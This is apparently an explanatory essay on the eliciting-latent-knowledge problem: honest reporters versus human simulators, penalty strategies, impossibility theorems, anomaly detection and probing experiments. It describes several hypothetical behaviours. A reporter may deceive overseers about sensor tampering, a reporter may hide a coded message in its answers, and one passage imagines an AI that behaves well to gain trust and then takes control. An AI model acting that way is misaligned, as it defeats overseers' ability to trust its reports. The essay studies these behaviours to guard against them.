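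People can often avoid the problem by asking a plainer question. "Does the visitor have the licence?" and "Could a jeweller sell what is on the pedestal?" both still have clear answers. Flint, Shimi and Miles agree that people can usually break a troublesome concept into simpler ones, but nobody knows how to reach concepts so simple that they never need revising. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to restate all of science and philosophy in terms of precise sensory experience, which proved very difficult.

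### Extending the easy cases step by step

Flint, Shimi and Miles try to make the worry more precise by supposing that someone has solved the problem and working out what else would follow. They start with an easy set of cases that people can label perfectly, such as plans that use only one of the vault's actuators. A method must then produce reporters that are both safe and helpful. A safe reporter never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", though it may answer "no" when the true answer is "yes". A helpful reporter answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. This second requirement rules out a reporter that memorises the labels and answers "no" to everything else.

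They also assume that the predictor's internal computation contains something the reporter can use. For example, the average of two particular neurons might reveal whether the diamond is in the vault. Anyone with such a method could then do the following:

1. Train a predictor, and use the labelled easy cases to find a safe and helpful reporter for it.
2. Collect the cases outside the easy set to which this reporter answers "yes". Since the reporter is safe, these answers are correct.
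3. Add these cases to the easy set.
4. Train another predictor, perhaps with different sensors or a different forecasting task, and use the larger set to find a reporter for it.
5. Repeat, and answer "yes" to a case whenever any of the reporters does.

Every reporter is safe, so the whole collection is too. If people can always find another predictor with a usable computation inside it, the process continues until it covers all cases. The owner could then label some nights when the vault carried out very simple plans and end up with correct answers about every plan it could carry out, including plans so strange that she would have to rethink what she means by "diamond".

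Flint, Shimi and Miles find this very hard to believe. They think extending "diamond" to such cases requires an intimate understanding of what people value, and it is unclear where that understanding could have come from, since the labels were deliberately free of value judgements. They suspect that a method with a safety guarantee will either not extend people's answers at all or extend them very far, and they don't think anyone can build one that starts from a limited set of easy cases.

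They looked for a formal proof of this and didn't find one, and they acknowledge that either half of the argument could be mistaken. Their conclusion also applies only to automatic methods. Researchers could still study a model piece by piece until they understood it and could find human concepts in it.

### Which step to reject

Commenters on the post found several gaps in the repeated procedure. One is that a method can improve forever without getting very far. Suppose the question is whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology, and the easy set contains short, simple essays. In each round, the method might learn only to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. It would solve new cases every round without making a mistake, but learn nothing about difficult essays. The reply was that the requirement may have to be stronger, so that each round solves a certain share of the remaining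 cases. If that share were 10%, less than 1% of the cases would be left after 44 rounds. But narrow elicitation can be solved without meeting this stronger requirement.

Any real method will also make some mistakes. If each round has a 1% chance of adding a wrong "yes" to the data, the data have about a 37% chance of still being clean after 100 rounds. Flint, Shimi and Miles suggest using separate reporters for a camera, a laser scanner and a microphone, and keeping only the cases on which they all agree. This works if the reporters make independent mistakes. But a commenter replied that no two kinds of sensor data are completely different, and a good replica of the diamond would presumably fool both the camera and the laser.

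Several commenters also objected that the procedure can't create information, because the new labels are derived from the old ones. Flint, Shimi and Miles agree that repeating it can't do better than the best possible inference from the original data. They use the procedure to derive an absurd conclusion and don't recommend it. They consider it an open question how much the original labels already determine, since the rounds might just be a slow way of working out what those labels imply.

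They argue that anyone who rejects the conclusion must deny one of three things: that every case has a true answer, that the method always extends to at least one more case, or that it stays safe. ARC has good reason to deny the first for borderline cases. One commenter pointed out that the argument begins with cases where the question has an objective answer, which should exclude a diamond ground to dust. By the end, it includes cases where the question's meaning depends on what people care about. If the unclear cases are left out, the finished reporter answers every clear question correctly. That is impressive but not absurd, because the reporter doesn't need to know how people would revise their concepts.

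ARC could also deny that people will always find another usable predictor. Its success condition only requires the reporter to answer as well as the model can, so the procedure may stop once there is no more knowledge to elicit from the predictors. Flint, Shimi and Miles would be surprised if no further forecasting task could yield another answer. This is the weakest step in their argument, because it assumes there is always more to learn from sensor data, even when the sensors have been useless from the start.

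Even so, someone or something has to keep the unclear cases out of the set. ARC can say that they don't belong there, but that doesn't show that a reporter could recognise them.

### The dog and the diamond

One commenter suggested that a reporter could solve some hard but clear cases and answer "ambiguous" to the rest. The AI choosing the vault's actions would look for plans that get a definite "yes", so it would have no reason to pick an ambiguous one.

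Flint, Shimi and Miles argue that knowing when to stop already requires an understanding of people's values. In the discussion, they give the example of a robot that operates on someone's pet dog and turns its whole body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs work perfectly, but it starves because its reversed biology can't use any food on Earth. An owner who didn't know that molecules can be left- or right-handed would be baffled, and even an autopsy would seem to show a healthy dog.

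Mirror-imaging is a simple geometric change, like moving the dog across the table or turning it round, neither of which harms it. Mirror-imaging a diamond would do no harm, because it doesn't affect anything people want from diamonds. The reporter can't refuse to answer whenever a case differs from its training data, because even a diamond in a new position on the pedestal differs from that data. It has to know which differences matter, and Flint, Shimi and Miles think this depends on what people value about dogs and diamonds.

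This is a strong objection to a reporter that relies only on a list of labelled dogs, but a weaker one to ARC. If the owner asks whether the dog will be able to eat, or whether it will be alive next month, she will get a clear and alarming answer. Flint, Shimi and Miles agree that the question about food would reveal the problem. People could argue about whether a dog with perfect organs and nothing it can digest is "healthy", but they don't need to settle this to reject the plan.

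The reporter may also need less knowledge of values than the example suggests. To answer well, it has to know that a healthy dog can normally go on living, which is a fact about dogs and about how people use the word "healthy". It could get this from the predictor. Flint, Shimi and Miles ask where the extra information could come from if it isn't in the labels. ARC would naturally answer that the predictor learned it while learning to forecast.

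Christiano and colleagues expect that a real predictor would already have a good model of human behaviour, but they doubt that this would make an honest reporter easier to train. The reporter could use the same knowledge to work out what a deceived person would say.

### When familiar cases settle a new one

Another commenter thought that every set of training examples must settle some further cases, such as those that follow from it logically, and that a reporter could safely extend its answers to those cases and no further. If so, the question is which further cases the labels settle. A simplified version of a related problem has an exact answer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) studies how to infer what a person values from her feedback on an AI system's behaviour when she may misunderstand what the system did.

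They assume that she judges each case $\xi$ by its features. Let $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ be the extent to which the case has feature $\omega$, and let $R_\omega$ be how much she likes that feature. Then the case's true value to her is

$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R_\omega$$

She rates only some cases $o$, and in each of them she goes by the features $\epsilon(o)$ that she believes it has. Lang and Forré prove that her ratings fix the value of a new case if its true features are a weighted sum of the features she believed the rated cases had:

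$$\lambda(\xi) = \sum_o Z_{\xi o}\,\epsilon(o)$$

The value of the new case is then the same weighted sum of her ratings. If this fails, and we know nothing else about her tastes, her ratings are consistent with more than one value for the new case.

The paragliding event makes a good illustration. Suppose that the organisers care about two features, a licence and experience, and rate how happy they are to let each pilot fly. The ratings here are invented:

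| Pilot | Licence | Experience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed veteran | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Complete novice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Licensed beginner | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Foreign veteran | 0 | 1 | Not yet rated |

If the organisers have rated only the licensed veteran and the novice, we can infer only that the two weights add up to 10. The licence could be worth 10 and experience nothing, which gives the foreign veteran 0, or the reverse, which gives the foreign veteran 10. The organisers understood both of the pilots they rated, but those ratings don't determine the foreign veteran's score.

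The licensed beginner's rating shows that the licence is worth 4, so experience is worth 6. The foreign veteran's features are the licensed veteran's minus the licensed beginner's, so the foreign veteran's rating must be 10 − 4 = 6. The earlier ratings determine this answer, so applying a concept to a new case doesn't always require a new value judgement.

Prior knowledge can make up for a missing case. If we know that the organisers care equally about licences and experience, we can work out from the licensed veteran's rating alone that each is worth 5. Lang and Forré give a similar example about children's stories, in which it helps to know in advance that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons.

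The result depends heavily on having the right list of features. Suppose the organisers may also value the combination of experience and a licence, because a pilot with both is especially reassuring. This adds a third feature, which is 1 only for pilots who have both. The licensed beginner still shows that the licence is worth 4, but the other 6 points could come from experience, the combination, or both. The foreign veteran's rating is uncertain again. Among the four kinds of pilot in the table, only rating the foreign veteran would settle it, and that is the decision the organisers were trying to avoid.

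Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has an explicit list of the features people use. They show that a longer list can safely replace the true one if it can represent all the same judgements, but the longer list may leave more cases open, as the combination does here. They suggest building such lists from the internal representations of large general-purpose AI models, but this proposal is preliminary and they haven't tested it.

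The theorem is about how much people like things, so it applies to factual questions only by analogy. But the analogy helps explain why the mirror-imaged dog is a harder case than the transistor attack on the vault's camera. Every dog anyone has judged had molecules of the usual handedness, so we can't tell from those judgements how much handedness matters. No one has judged a transistor attack either, but anyone who understands "in the vault" knows that the method of removal makes no difference to whether the diamond is there. A question seems to stay clear in a strange situation if people already know that the strange part is irrelevant to the answer, or if they have judged enough cases in which that part varied.

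Mistaken labels can also mislead a learner that doesn't know what the labellers believed. Suppose the organisers have rated only the licensed veteran and the novice when another unlicensed veteran arrives with a forged licence, and they give him a 10. A learner that goes by his true features will conclude that experience is worth 10 and the licence nothing. If the learner knows what the organisers believed, it will treat this as a second rating of a licensed veteran and won't be misled. Lang and Forré reach the same result for a person who overlooks a security flaw in some code, as long as the learner knows that she missed the flaw and has also seen her rate code whose flaw she noticed. For the vault, the learner would need to know which labels came from people who had been fooled, which is hard to find out when the fakes are perfect.

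### What the model believes

Even when a question is clear, it may be hard to tell which part of the model contains its answer, because a model can represent a claim without believing it. Suppose the vault has a human guard. To forecast the footage, the predictor has to forecast what the guard will do, which depends on where he thinks the diamond is. So the predictor may have one variable for where the diamond is and another for where the guard thinks it is. The two variables agree on every easy night, so the reporter could learn to read either one. On the night of a perfect fake, a reporter that reads the guard's belief will say the diamond is still there.

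This reporter reads a representation that is in the predictor, but the wrong one. It isn't quite a human simulator, because it doesn't reproduce the questioner's reasoning. Other representations could be even harder to tell apart from the predictor's own beliefs. If the predictor also tracks what a rival AI with access to the same sensors would conclude, the rival will agree with the predictor almost all the time.

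Sometimes a model may have no single belief about the diamond. One part of the model might track the images and another the vault's actions, and its forecasts might depend on both. When the images are faked, the first part represents the diamond as present and the second represents it as gone. The first part was right throughout training, so a reporter could do well in training by always reporting what that part represents. It's not obvious how to combine the two into what the model as a whole believes.

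The predictor may also know something without representing it directly. It might represent that the display case was open for four seconds and that a visitor's bag was slightly heavier when he left, but have no variable for the diamond's location. Asked whether the diamond is still there, an honest reporter would have to combine these facts and answer "no". So a reporter has to draw some inferences, but one that infers too freely may fill the gaps with what usually happens and answer "yes".

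ARC's criteria for knowledge help with the guard. His belief doesn't track the diamond on the night of the fake, but the predictor's variable does, and the predictor needs that variable if the fake will later show up on film. The criteria help less when parts of a model conflict or when the answer requires a long inference. ARC could set such cases aside, as it does borderline cases, but the narrow version would then have unclear boundaries around both what a model knows and what a question means.

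Training the reporter to report what is true instead of what the predictor believes wouldn't remove these difficulties. People would have to specify what makes an answer true for every question they might ask, which seems harder than specifying what counts as a diamond. The reporter would also have to be right when the predictor was wrong, so it would need to investigate the world for itself. That would make it less useful for finding out what the predictor believes.

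### Working without a line

ARC's main reply is that it doesn't need an exact boundary between clear and unclear questions, because disputed cases never decide a round of the builder-breaker game. Christiano and colleagues describe the facts they want to ask about as "not philosophically fraught". People know what it means for a camera not to show what is really in the room, even if they couldn't define "camera" or "room" for every possible world.

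ARC also describes a toy world in which clear answers certainly exist, based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead and change according to fixed rules. The imaginary people in this world see only counts of live cells, which they explain using a few kinds of object. For example, an object they call D has five cells and moves diagonally. The predictor tracks every cell. When someone asks where the D now at (4, 10) will be in four steps, the answer is (5, 11). An honest reporter can answer such questions by translating "D" into its exact pattern of cells and checking the probability the predictor assigns to that pattern at each place.

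Even here, some cases are unclear. The people use "active" as a catch-all for confusing things that seem to grow and shrink at random. They might call a large machine active because they can't follow its rules, although nothing about it is random. D could also be unclear, because its five cells might appear for a single step in a crowded region where the neighbouring cells will destroy them at once. ARC's example reporter checks only the pattern, so it would count this as a D, but the people may have meant something that keeps moving. They can avoid the dispute by asking whether a D will arrive at (5, 11), just as the dog's owner can ask whether her dog will be alive next month.

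ARC seems right that clear cases don't depend on a precise boundary. This is enough to reject a strategy whose reporter answers that nothing was stolen when a theft clearly occurred. Someone who relies on a reporter to approve plans has a harder task, because she needs to know whether a given "yes" is about a clear case. Unclear cases may be very rare among all possible plans but common among the plans that reach her. This is because the search for plans will favour one that gets a "yes" only because a concept is vague, if that plan is easier to carry out than those that clearly deserve a "yes".

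ARC's success condition doesn't require the reporter to point out ambiguity, but people could ask the reporter, "If we knew everything that had happened, would we disagree about this answer?" Flint, Shimi and Miles discuss a similar question, whether a person's concepts are enough to understand what is happening. They argue that a reporter would need to understand people's values to answer it.

An AI would need to understand something about unclear questions to identify them, but probably much less than it would need to settle them. It could predict that doctors would disagree about whether the hospital patients in an ambiguous condition were alive, without knowing which side would win or which side should. Predicting disagreement is easiest when people already have the concepts they would use to argue, and harder when they would first have to learn new ones. The dog's owner, for example,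 would have to learn about the handedness of molecules before she could see anything to argue about.

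## Is the narrow version easier to solve?

A researcher who sets aside unclear cases like the powdered diamond and the mirror-imaged dog still has to train a reporter that answers honestly about everything else. ARC thinks this is easier than the ambitious problem. Some of its reasons are good, but the main obstacle, the human simulator, is as much of a problem for clear questions as for unclear ones.

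### What clear questions make easier

Clear questions let the builder and the breaker agree that a strategy has failed without first agreeing on what knowledge is. This also speeds up the work, and Christiano and colleagues think they can test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one. They can also leave aside much of what other alignment theorists study, such as the complexity of human values, the nature of agency and the choice of a decision theory.

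Clear questions also make better training data. In ARC's setup, a person watches a scene and asks a question that she thinks has an unambiguous answer, and she can skip anything she isn't sure about. Her answers about borderline cases would depend partly on her mood or upbringing, and a human simulator could copy those quirks.

ARC also believes the methods it has explored probably can't solve the ambitious version. It doesn't argue for this in detail, but a plausible argument is that all of these methods look for a link between the predictor's variables and concepts that people already have. There should be such a link for "the diamond is on the pedestal", but not for an influence that nobody has a concept for. This is evidence that the ambitious version is harder, but it doesn't show that the narrow one is easy.

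A human simulator gives the wrong answer about a perfect fake no matter how clear the question is. To get rid of the simulator, a builder can look for labels it would get wrong, or a penalty that makes training prefer the direct translator.

### Better labels

One way to get better labels is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the scene, since she knows what happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of three and exploits one. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. Unlike an honest reporter, a reporter that imitates the observer gets this scene wrong.

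A reporter could instead imitate a tireless observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. It would agree with the operator on every training scene, because the operator can only use tricks that a person could think of. But it would fail on the transistor attack, which relies on physics that no person knows.

AI assistants might close this gap by teaching people new science, so that the operator could carry out and label much subtler tricks. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and teach as well as they can. But the predictor learned by adjusting its parameters to fit data, while people learn through steps they can follow, and there is no particular reason to expect both methods to produce the same knowledge for the same amount of computation. If the assistants can't teach everything the predictor knows within the budget, a reporter can imitate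 the best-taught person, answer correctly on every training scene, and miss a theft that can't be recognized without the remaining knowledge.

A more speculative method, imitative generalisation, would search directly for the changes to people's picture of the world that most improve their predictions. People would then adopt the new picture and use it to label scenes. In the worst case, though, the picture that predicts best contains nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, so people could predict the video perfectly and still not know how to answer the owner's question.

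Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens who are simulating our universe and hand us their program. Working out the universe's rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the program, we might find ourselves in it within a few years, and the right match might then be obvious. But Christiano and colleagues want a procedure for recognising the right match in any program, and they don't have one.

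### Penalties on the reporter

If both reporters answer every training question correctly, the labels can't distinguish them, but a penalty might. The builder adds the penalty to the reporter's loss, so training favours the reporter with the smaller penalty. ARC looked for a penalty that would always be larger for the human simulator.

Favoring shorter reporters during training can select a human simulator over an honest translator once the predictor is large enough. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about the world, while a translator needs only definitions of the concepts it reports. Those definitions can get longer as the predictor grows, but the model of people doesn't. In ARC's Game of Life example, an honest reporter stores the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object. If the object called D had five million cells instead of five, the reporter would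 have to store all of them, while a human simulator would still need little more than the rule that D moves diagonally. At some size the simulator becomes shorter, and training picks a reporter that gives the same answers for a replica as for the diamond.

A penalty on computation time looks more promising, because the predictor has already done much of the computation the translator needs. The translator can look up where the diamond is, while the simulator has to reason from the video as a person would. The penalty fails if that reasoning is easy on the training scenes. If the predictor has ten trillion nodes, looking up an answer might mean reading a great many of them, and reasoning like a person could take less time.

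Harder scenes would slow the simulator down, but they help only if the translator can handle them. An encrypted message, for example, would probably be too hard for both. Christiano and colleagues think this case is much more hopeful than the earlier ones, because someone might design a dataset on which the translator is reliably faster.

The builder could also penalise a reporter for reading late parts of the predictor's computation. Suppose the predictor computes the night's events in order, and the thief's screen tears an hour after the theft. An honest reporter can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. A human simulator has to read the later footage of the torn screen, because what a person would believe depends on it. The penalty therefore favours the honest reporter in this case.

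Now suppose that a more careful thief corrupts the camera at two, so that nobody will ever find a clue, and decides later whether to take the diamond. At two it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain that it will be. A reporter can read less by answering "yes" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. This shortcut is correct on the training nights, when nobody is fooled, but wrong if the careful thief takes the diamond.

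A translator also differs from a human simulator in being specific to one predictor. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether the 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which would give nonsense with a predictor that arranged its nodes differently. A human simulator reads only the video, so it works with many predictors, and the builder could penalise it for that.

However, a simulator could store a description of the predictor it was trained with and give nonsense answers with any other. This would lengthen the simulator only by the description, which is short if the predictor applies a few laws of physics to an enormous number of atoms. The translator could be very long in that same case.

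### Catching an inconsistent story

A human simulator generates a plausible story about each night separately, so the stories may contradict each other. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Some of the vault's plans repeatedly access one memory location, which the predictor has learned can corrupt the camera. For these plans, it assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the vault stopping the robber. People notice the memory access but see no significance in it, so they put both chances at 1%.

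The camera therefore shows a safe diamond on about half of these nights, although people would expect it on about 2%. The two reporters explain this differently:

| How often the reporter answers that... | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| the vault tampered with the camera | 49% | About 25% |
| the diamond is safe | 1% | About 25% |
| both happened | About 0.5% | Less than 1% |
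| both happened, if the two were unrelated | About 0.5% | About 6% |

The simulator's answers make the two events look like alternatives, because a person who sees a safe diamond needs only one explanation for it. The translator's answers don't show this pattern, so the builder could penalise reporters whose answers do.

A dishonest reporter could learn to look for these patterns and adjust its answers to remove them. It would need to know in which direction people's forecasts are wrong, which seems to require running the whole predictor many times. But a much smaller model that is only somewhat better than people's might be enough. For example, if people's model has size $N$, the reporter might need a model of size only $2N$, while the predictor might have size $10^{12}N$. Adjusting the answers would then take very little compute compared with translating honestly. ARC says this argument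 is far from conclusive, and thinks there may be a consistency check that gives the translator a large advantage.

These counterexamples describe possible worlds, and some depend on unknown quantities, such as how long a translator for a real predictor would be. If ARC had to handle a powerful AI at short notice, it would use most of these penalties anyway. It would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. Only one reporter would have to notice the problem, as long as training hadn't rewarded any of them for raising alarms.

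This would probably not be enough for a predictor that also learns while it makes predictions. While forecasting a night at the vault, it might train a small model of an unfamiliar lock, and that model would have latent knowledge too. To report that knowledge, the reporter would need to train a second reporter on the small model, and the second reporter might well answer as a person would. ARC thinks its practical methods would almost certainly fail for large enough models of this kind. In 2021, ARC couldn't tell whether matching the predictor's concepts to people's was 50% of the remaining difficulty or 5%.

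### How many mistakes the labels can contain

So far the labels have been perfect. When a label is wrong, a human simulator can copy the mistake and score better than an honest reporter. A penalty that favours the honest reporter makes up for some of these mistakes, and Christiano and colleagues call the amount it can make up for the margin of error. They don't give a formula, but their loss function implies one. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of training questions on which the label marks the honest answer as wrong. Let $R_T$ and $R_S$ be the penalties on the translator and the simulator, and let $\lambda$ be the weight given to penalties. If the simulator copies every mistake, training prefers the translator when

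$$\varepsilon < \lambda\,(R_S - R_T)$$

If $\lambda = 0.1$, as in ARC's sample code, and the simulator's penalty is larger by 0.01, the labels can contain up to one mistake in 1,000. If the simulator's penalty is smaller, as in the counterexamples above, the right-hand side is negative and training produces the simulator even with perfect labels. This is why ARC worries less about mistakes in the labels than about finding a penalty that works.

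Needing fewer examples also provides a margin. If 10,000 are enough to train the honest reporter, ARC reckons that people can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000, because the whole set will then probably contain no mistakes. The chance of a set with no mistakes is about 90% at an error rate of one in 100,000, and 37% at one in 10,000. With a billion examples, the error rate would have to be well below one in a billion.

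ARC suspects that an honest reporter will need a lot of data, because the hardest cases are those in which the honest reporter is complex compared with the predictor. Some ways of learning from less data could also backfire. For instance, a reporter that shares parameters with the predictor might more easily reuse the predictor's model of people to simulate them.

The narrow version helps here because a labeller can decline to answer. But she will only decline if she has doubts, and a perfect fake raises none. ARC would therefore train another AI to point out how she might be wrong. ARC would also look for the few examples that have an unusually large effect on the reporter's behaviour in confusing situations, and relabel them more carefully or discard them.

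### A theorem that grants the clear questions

The 2026 impossibility theorems apply even if the training data is perfectly clean. Friedl and colleagues represent the environment as a causal influence diagram, a Bayes net with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and its reward. In their main example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects these measurements, but nobody measures it and the developers can't see it, so the reward can't depend on it directly.

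An evaluator gives the agent a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's own best guess, and 0 otherwise. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable on the training data if it earns the maximum reward under every set of conditions it encountered in training.

The first theorem covers an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. For example, always mistaking a certain kind of glass for diamond is learnable, but occasionally pressing the wrong key at random isn't. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, only an agent that simulates the evaluator can earn the full reward.

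This is stricter than ARC's margin of error because it requires the agent to get the maximum reward. A translator that scores slightly worse than the simulator isn't robustly capable in this sense, even if training selects it because of a penalty.

Friedl and colleagues' second theorem concerns an evaluator who makes mistakes only outside training. They compare two goals the agent might acquire, stating the truth and matching the evaluator. In training, the same behaviour is best for both goals. For example, an AI might be trained to judge whether code is correct, using snippets that an engineer has labelled perfectly. Given new code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, an agent that states the truth answers "incorrect", and one that matches the engineer answers "correct". A training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce either one.

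The theorems assume more than ARC's narrow version does. Every question asks for the value of one variable that the agent and its developers share, so all the questions are clear and nobody has to work out which part of the model corresponds to "diamond". Clear questions and shared concepts still don't remove the risk of a simulator.

The theorem applies only to indifferent strategies. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. So even if ordinary training strongly favoured honest agents, it would count as indifferent until somebody had good reason to believe this. Given this definition, the second theorem follows fairly directly from the observation that honest agents and simulators behave alike in training.

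ARC's penalties are meant to avoid indifference, and the theorem doesn't show that they fail. A penalty on length might even work in the setting that Friedl and colleagues describe, because the translator wouldn't need a long dictionary there, and ARC's counterexample to that penalty depends on the dictionary being long. The theorem shows that training needs something to favour the honest agent even if the two sides share their concepts, and ARC's counterexamples show how hard that is to find when the concepts differ.

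### What followed ARC's 2021 odds

In December 2021, before the contest and the theorems, Christiano estimated a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance that researchers would make enough progress within a year to change the whole picture. He and his colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either have made significant progress towards a solution or understand clearly why the problem was hard.

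The contest of early 2022 set a modest standard. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a winning strategy had to handle every counterexample listed so far, so that the breaker would need a new one, but it didn't have to work. An early round brought in 30 proposals from 25 people, and the Alignment Research Center awarded eight of them a total of $70,000. In the final results, the center gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000.

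Sam Marks, one of the prizewinners, proposed requiring the reporter's answers to change smoothly. Suppose a robber makes ten attempts to put up a screen in front of the camera, taking one second the first time and halving the time on each later attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between two frames. A human simulator reports the theft nine times and then answers that the diamond is safe. An honest reporter gives nearly the same answer every time, because almost nothing has changed.

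To use this, the builder has to measure how much the world has changed. The change in the predictor's internal state is the obvious measure, but it may be unreliable because the predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence would barely change the state, but the world it describes would be very different. An honest reporter would then have to change its answers abruptly, and the simulator could be smoother.

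The other proposals below failed for different reasons, but every reporter that defeats one of them could wrongly answer that a stolen diamond is still in the vault.

| Strategy | Why it might favour honesty | A reporter that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help a second AI guess the predictor's internal state | True answers carry a lot of information about that state | One that hides a code in answers nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon |
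| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | The first might well be honest, and each later one needs only a small update | One that simulates people whenever the predictor uses a new way of forecasting |
| Change the predictor's state until the reporter's answer changes, then see whether the consequences make sense | A change to the true cause should have believable effects | One that reads a tiny change as a coded instruction and makes up the consequences |
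| Train on more and more careful evaluators | The reporter might extrapolate to the truth | One that imitates an evaluator a little more careful than any in training, whom some fakes still deceive |
| Let the predictor hand over some of its reasoning to a model of human reasoning | It has to describe the situation honestly to get useful help | One that describes an invented situation designed to make that model do a useful calculation |

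Some of these reporters only work under extra pessimistic assumptions, and ARC awarded prizes partly on that basis. For example, it isn't clear that a reporter could hide a useful code in its answers without a lot of computation. The contest therefore produced counterexamples beyond ARC's first ones, but it didn't show that the problem has no solution. In 2026, Friedl and colleagues offered no solutions of their own and still hoped other researchers would propose some.

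### Asking only for the usual reasons

The approach that most excited ARC in 2021 was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent. If people expect a diamond to stay where it is, an honest reporter's answers will be consistent because the predictor represents a diamond that stays put, while a human simulator's will be consistent because it searches for a story that people will find consistent. A builder who could trace these reasons could prefer the honest reporter, even if both gave the same answers. Christiano and colleagues admitted that they couldn't yet define what a reason is.

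In November 2022, the Alignment Research Center published *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes a related idea that Christiano had developed with Mark Xu. The idea is to find the normal reason for a reassuring forecast and check whether that reason still applies on a new night.

This requires much less than building a reporter. Nobody has to match the predictor's variables with "diamond", "thief" or "camera", because the owner only needs to know whether the forecast looks reassuring for the usual reason. That avoids the long dictionary that caused so much trouble for the penalties. She still needs a set of nights she knows are free of tampering, and she can't ask about anything else.

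Most of the difficulty is then in saying what a reason is. Filan (2023) interviewed Xu about this and about ARC's paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which tries to make rough mathematical reasoning precise. The basic idea is to assume two things are unrelated until there is an argument that they aren't. If one part of a network is active on 10% of nights and another on 20%, one would guess that both are active on 2%. If both are active on 9%, the difference needs explaining. ARC hoped a theory of such explanations would let it define an anomaly mathematically, as a case the usual explanation doesn't cover.

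Even with a good definition, somebody would have to decide how much a reason may vary before it counts as a different one. Suppose an AI behaves well in training only because it wants to be trusted and gain power later, and then seizes control after its release. Its reason is the same in both cases if described broadly, so a detector that compares broad reasons raises no alarm. A detector that compares very detailed reasons would catch the takeover, but it might also raise an alarm whenever the AI responded sensibly to a new situation.

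Sensor tampering is an easier case because the owner can ask about the camera footage instead of the AI's motives. On the trusted nights, she knows that a diamond in front of a working camera produced the footage. She can then ask whether tonight's footage has the same cause, whatever the AI is trying to achieve.

Useful plans can also be unusual, like the medical treatment that no doctor understands. Commenting on the Alignment Research Center's post, a reader called Vaniver thought the typical important case would look more like "wanting to do things for unusual reasons". If so, people would have to specify which unusual parts of each plan they want, and for a complicated plan that could be as hard as asking a reporter the right questions.

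Later work has given the method a smaller role than ARC had in mind. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes it as a signal that flags unusual behaviour without assuming what triggers it, which developers could use to filter out suspicious episodes or start a deeper investigation. A signal that misses some thefts can still be useful to an investigator, but not to an owner who relies on it to approve plans.

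It isn't yet clear that tracing a model's reasons works better than checking whether its internal state looks unusual. The *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* from EleutherAI, an AI research group, reports that none of the group's methods for tracing mechanisms consistently beat simpler ones that looked only at the model's activations, the numbers it computes along the way.

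## What experiments on language models show

Most experiments on latent knowledge also use activations, but from language models instead of vault controllers. To judge how much such an experiment reveals about ARC's problem, it helps to ask whether the question put to the model was clear, whether the test situation differed from the training cases, and whether the experimenters knew the true answer.

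Experimenters need to know the true answer to score an elicitation method, but users need the method when nobody knows the answer. It is hard to find test cases that are unfamiliar and still have known answers, so the best experimenters can do is withhold the answers from the method and make the cases as unfamiliar as they can.

### From activations to a score

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic mistakes when the prompt contains the name Bob and to answer correctly when it contains the name Alice. They used eight base models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, and twelve sets of two-choice questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models.

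In the addition set, the model sees a sum with a proposed result and answers true or false. With Alice's name, 31 + 48 = 79 counts as true. Bob accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 79 and accepts 89. The experiment tests whether the model's activations still contain the right answer when its output follows Bob's rule.

To find out, the researchers used probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The most successful kind of probe worked like this:

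1. Take the easiest quarter of the sums, those with the smallest smaller number, and present them with Alice's name.
2. Run the model twice on each sum, once with "True" added at the end and once with "False". Record the activations at one layer both times and join them into a single list of numbers $x$.
3. Find weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)})$ is close to 1 for correct sums and close to 0 for incorrect ones.
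4. Do the same for every layer, and test each probe on other easy sums with Alice's name. Keep the earliest layer whose lead over guessing is at least 95% of the best layer's lead.
5. Apply this probe, without further training, to the hardest quarter of the sums, now with Bob's name.
6. Compare the probe's scores with the true answers.

Averaged over models and question sets, the probe scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on true answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87 on her hard questions. The share of the gap that the honest probe recovered is

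$$\frac{0.79 - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53} \approx 0.76$$

Mallen and colleagues report that the probe recovered 75% of the gap, presumably calculated from unrounded figures. It recovered 89% when it had to move only from Alice to Bob, and not also to harder questions. The average covers widely varying results, such as 81% on addition and only 40% on a set of science questions.

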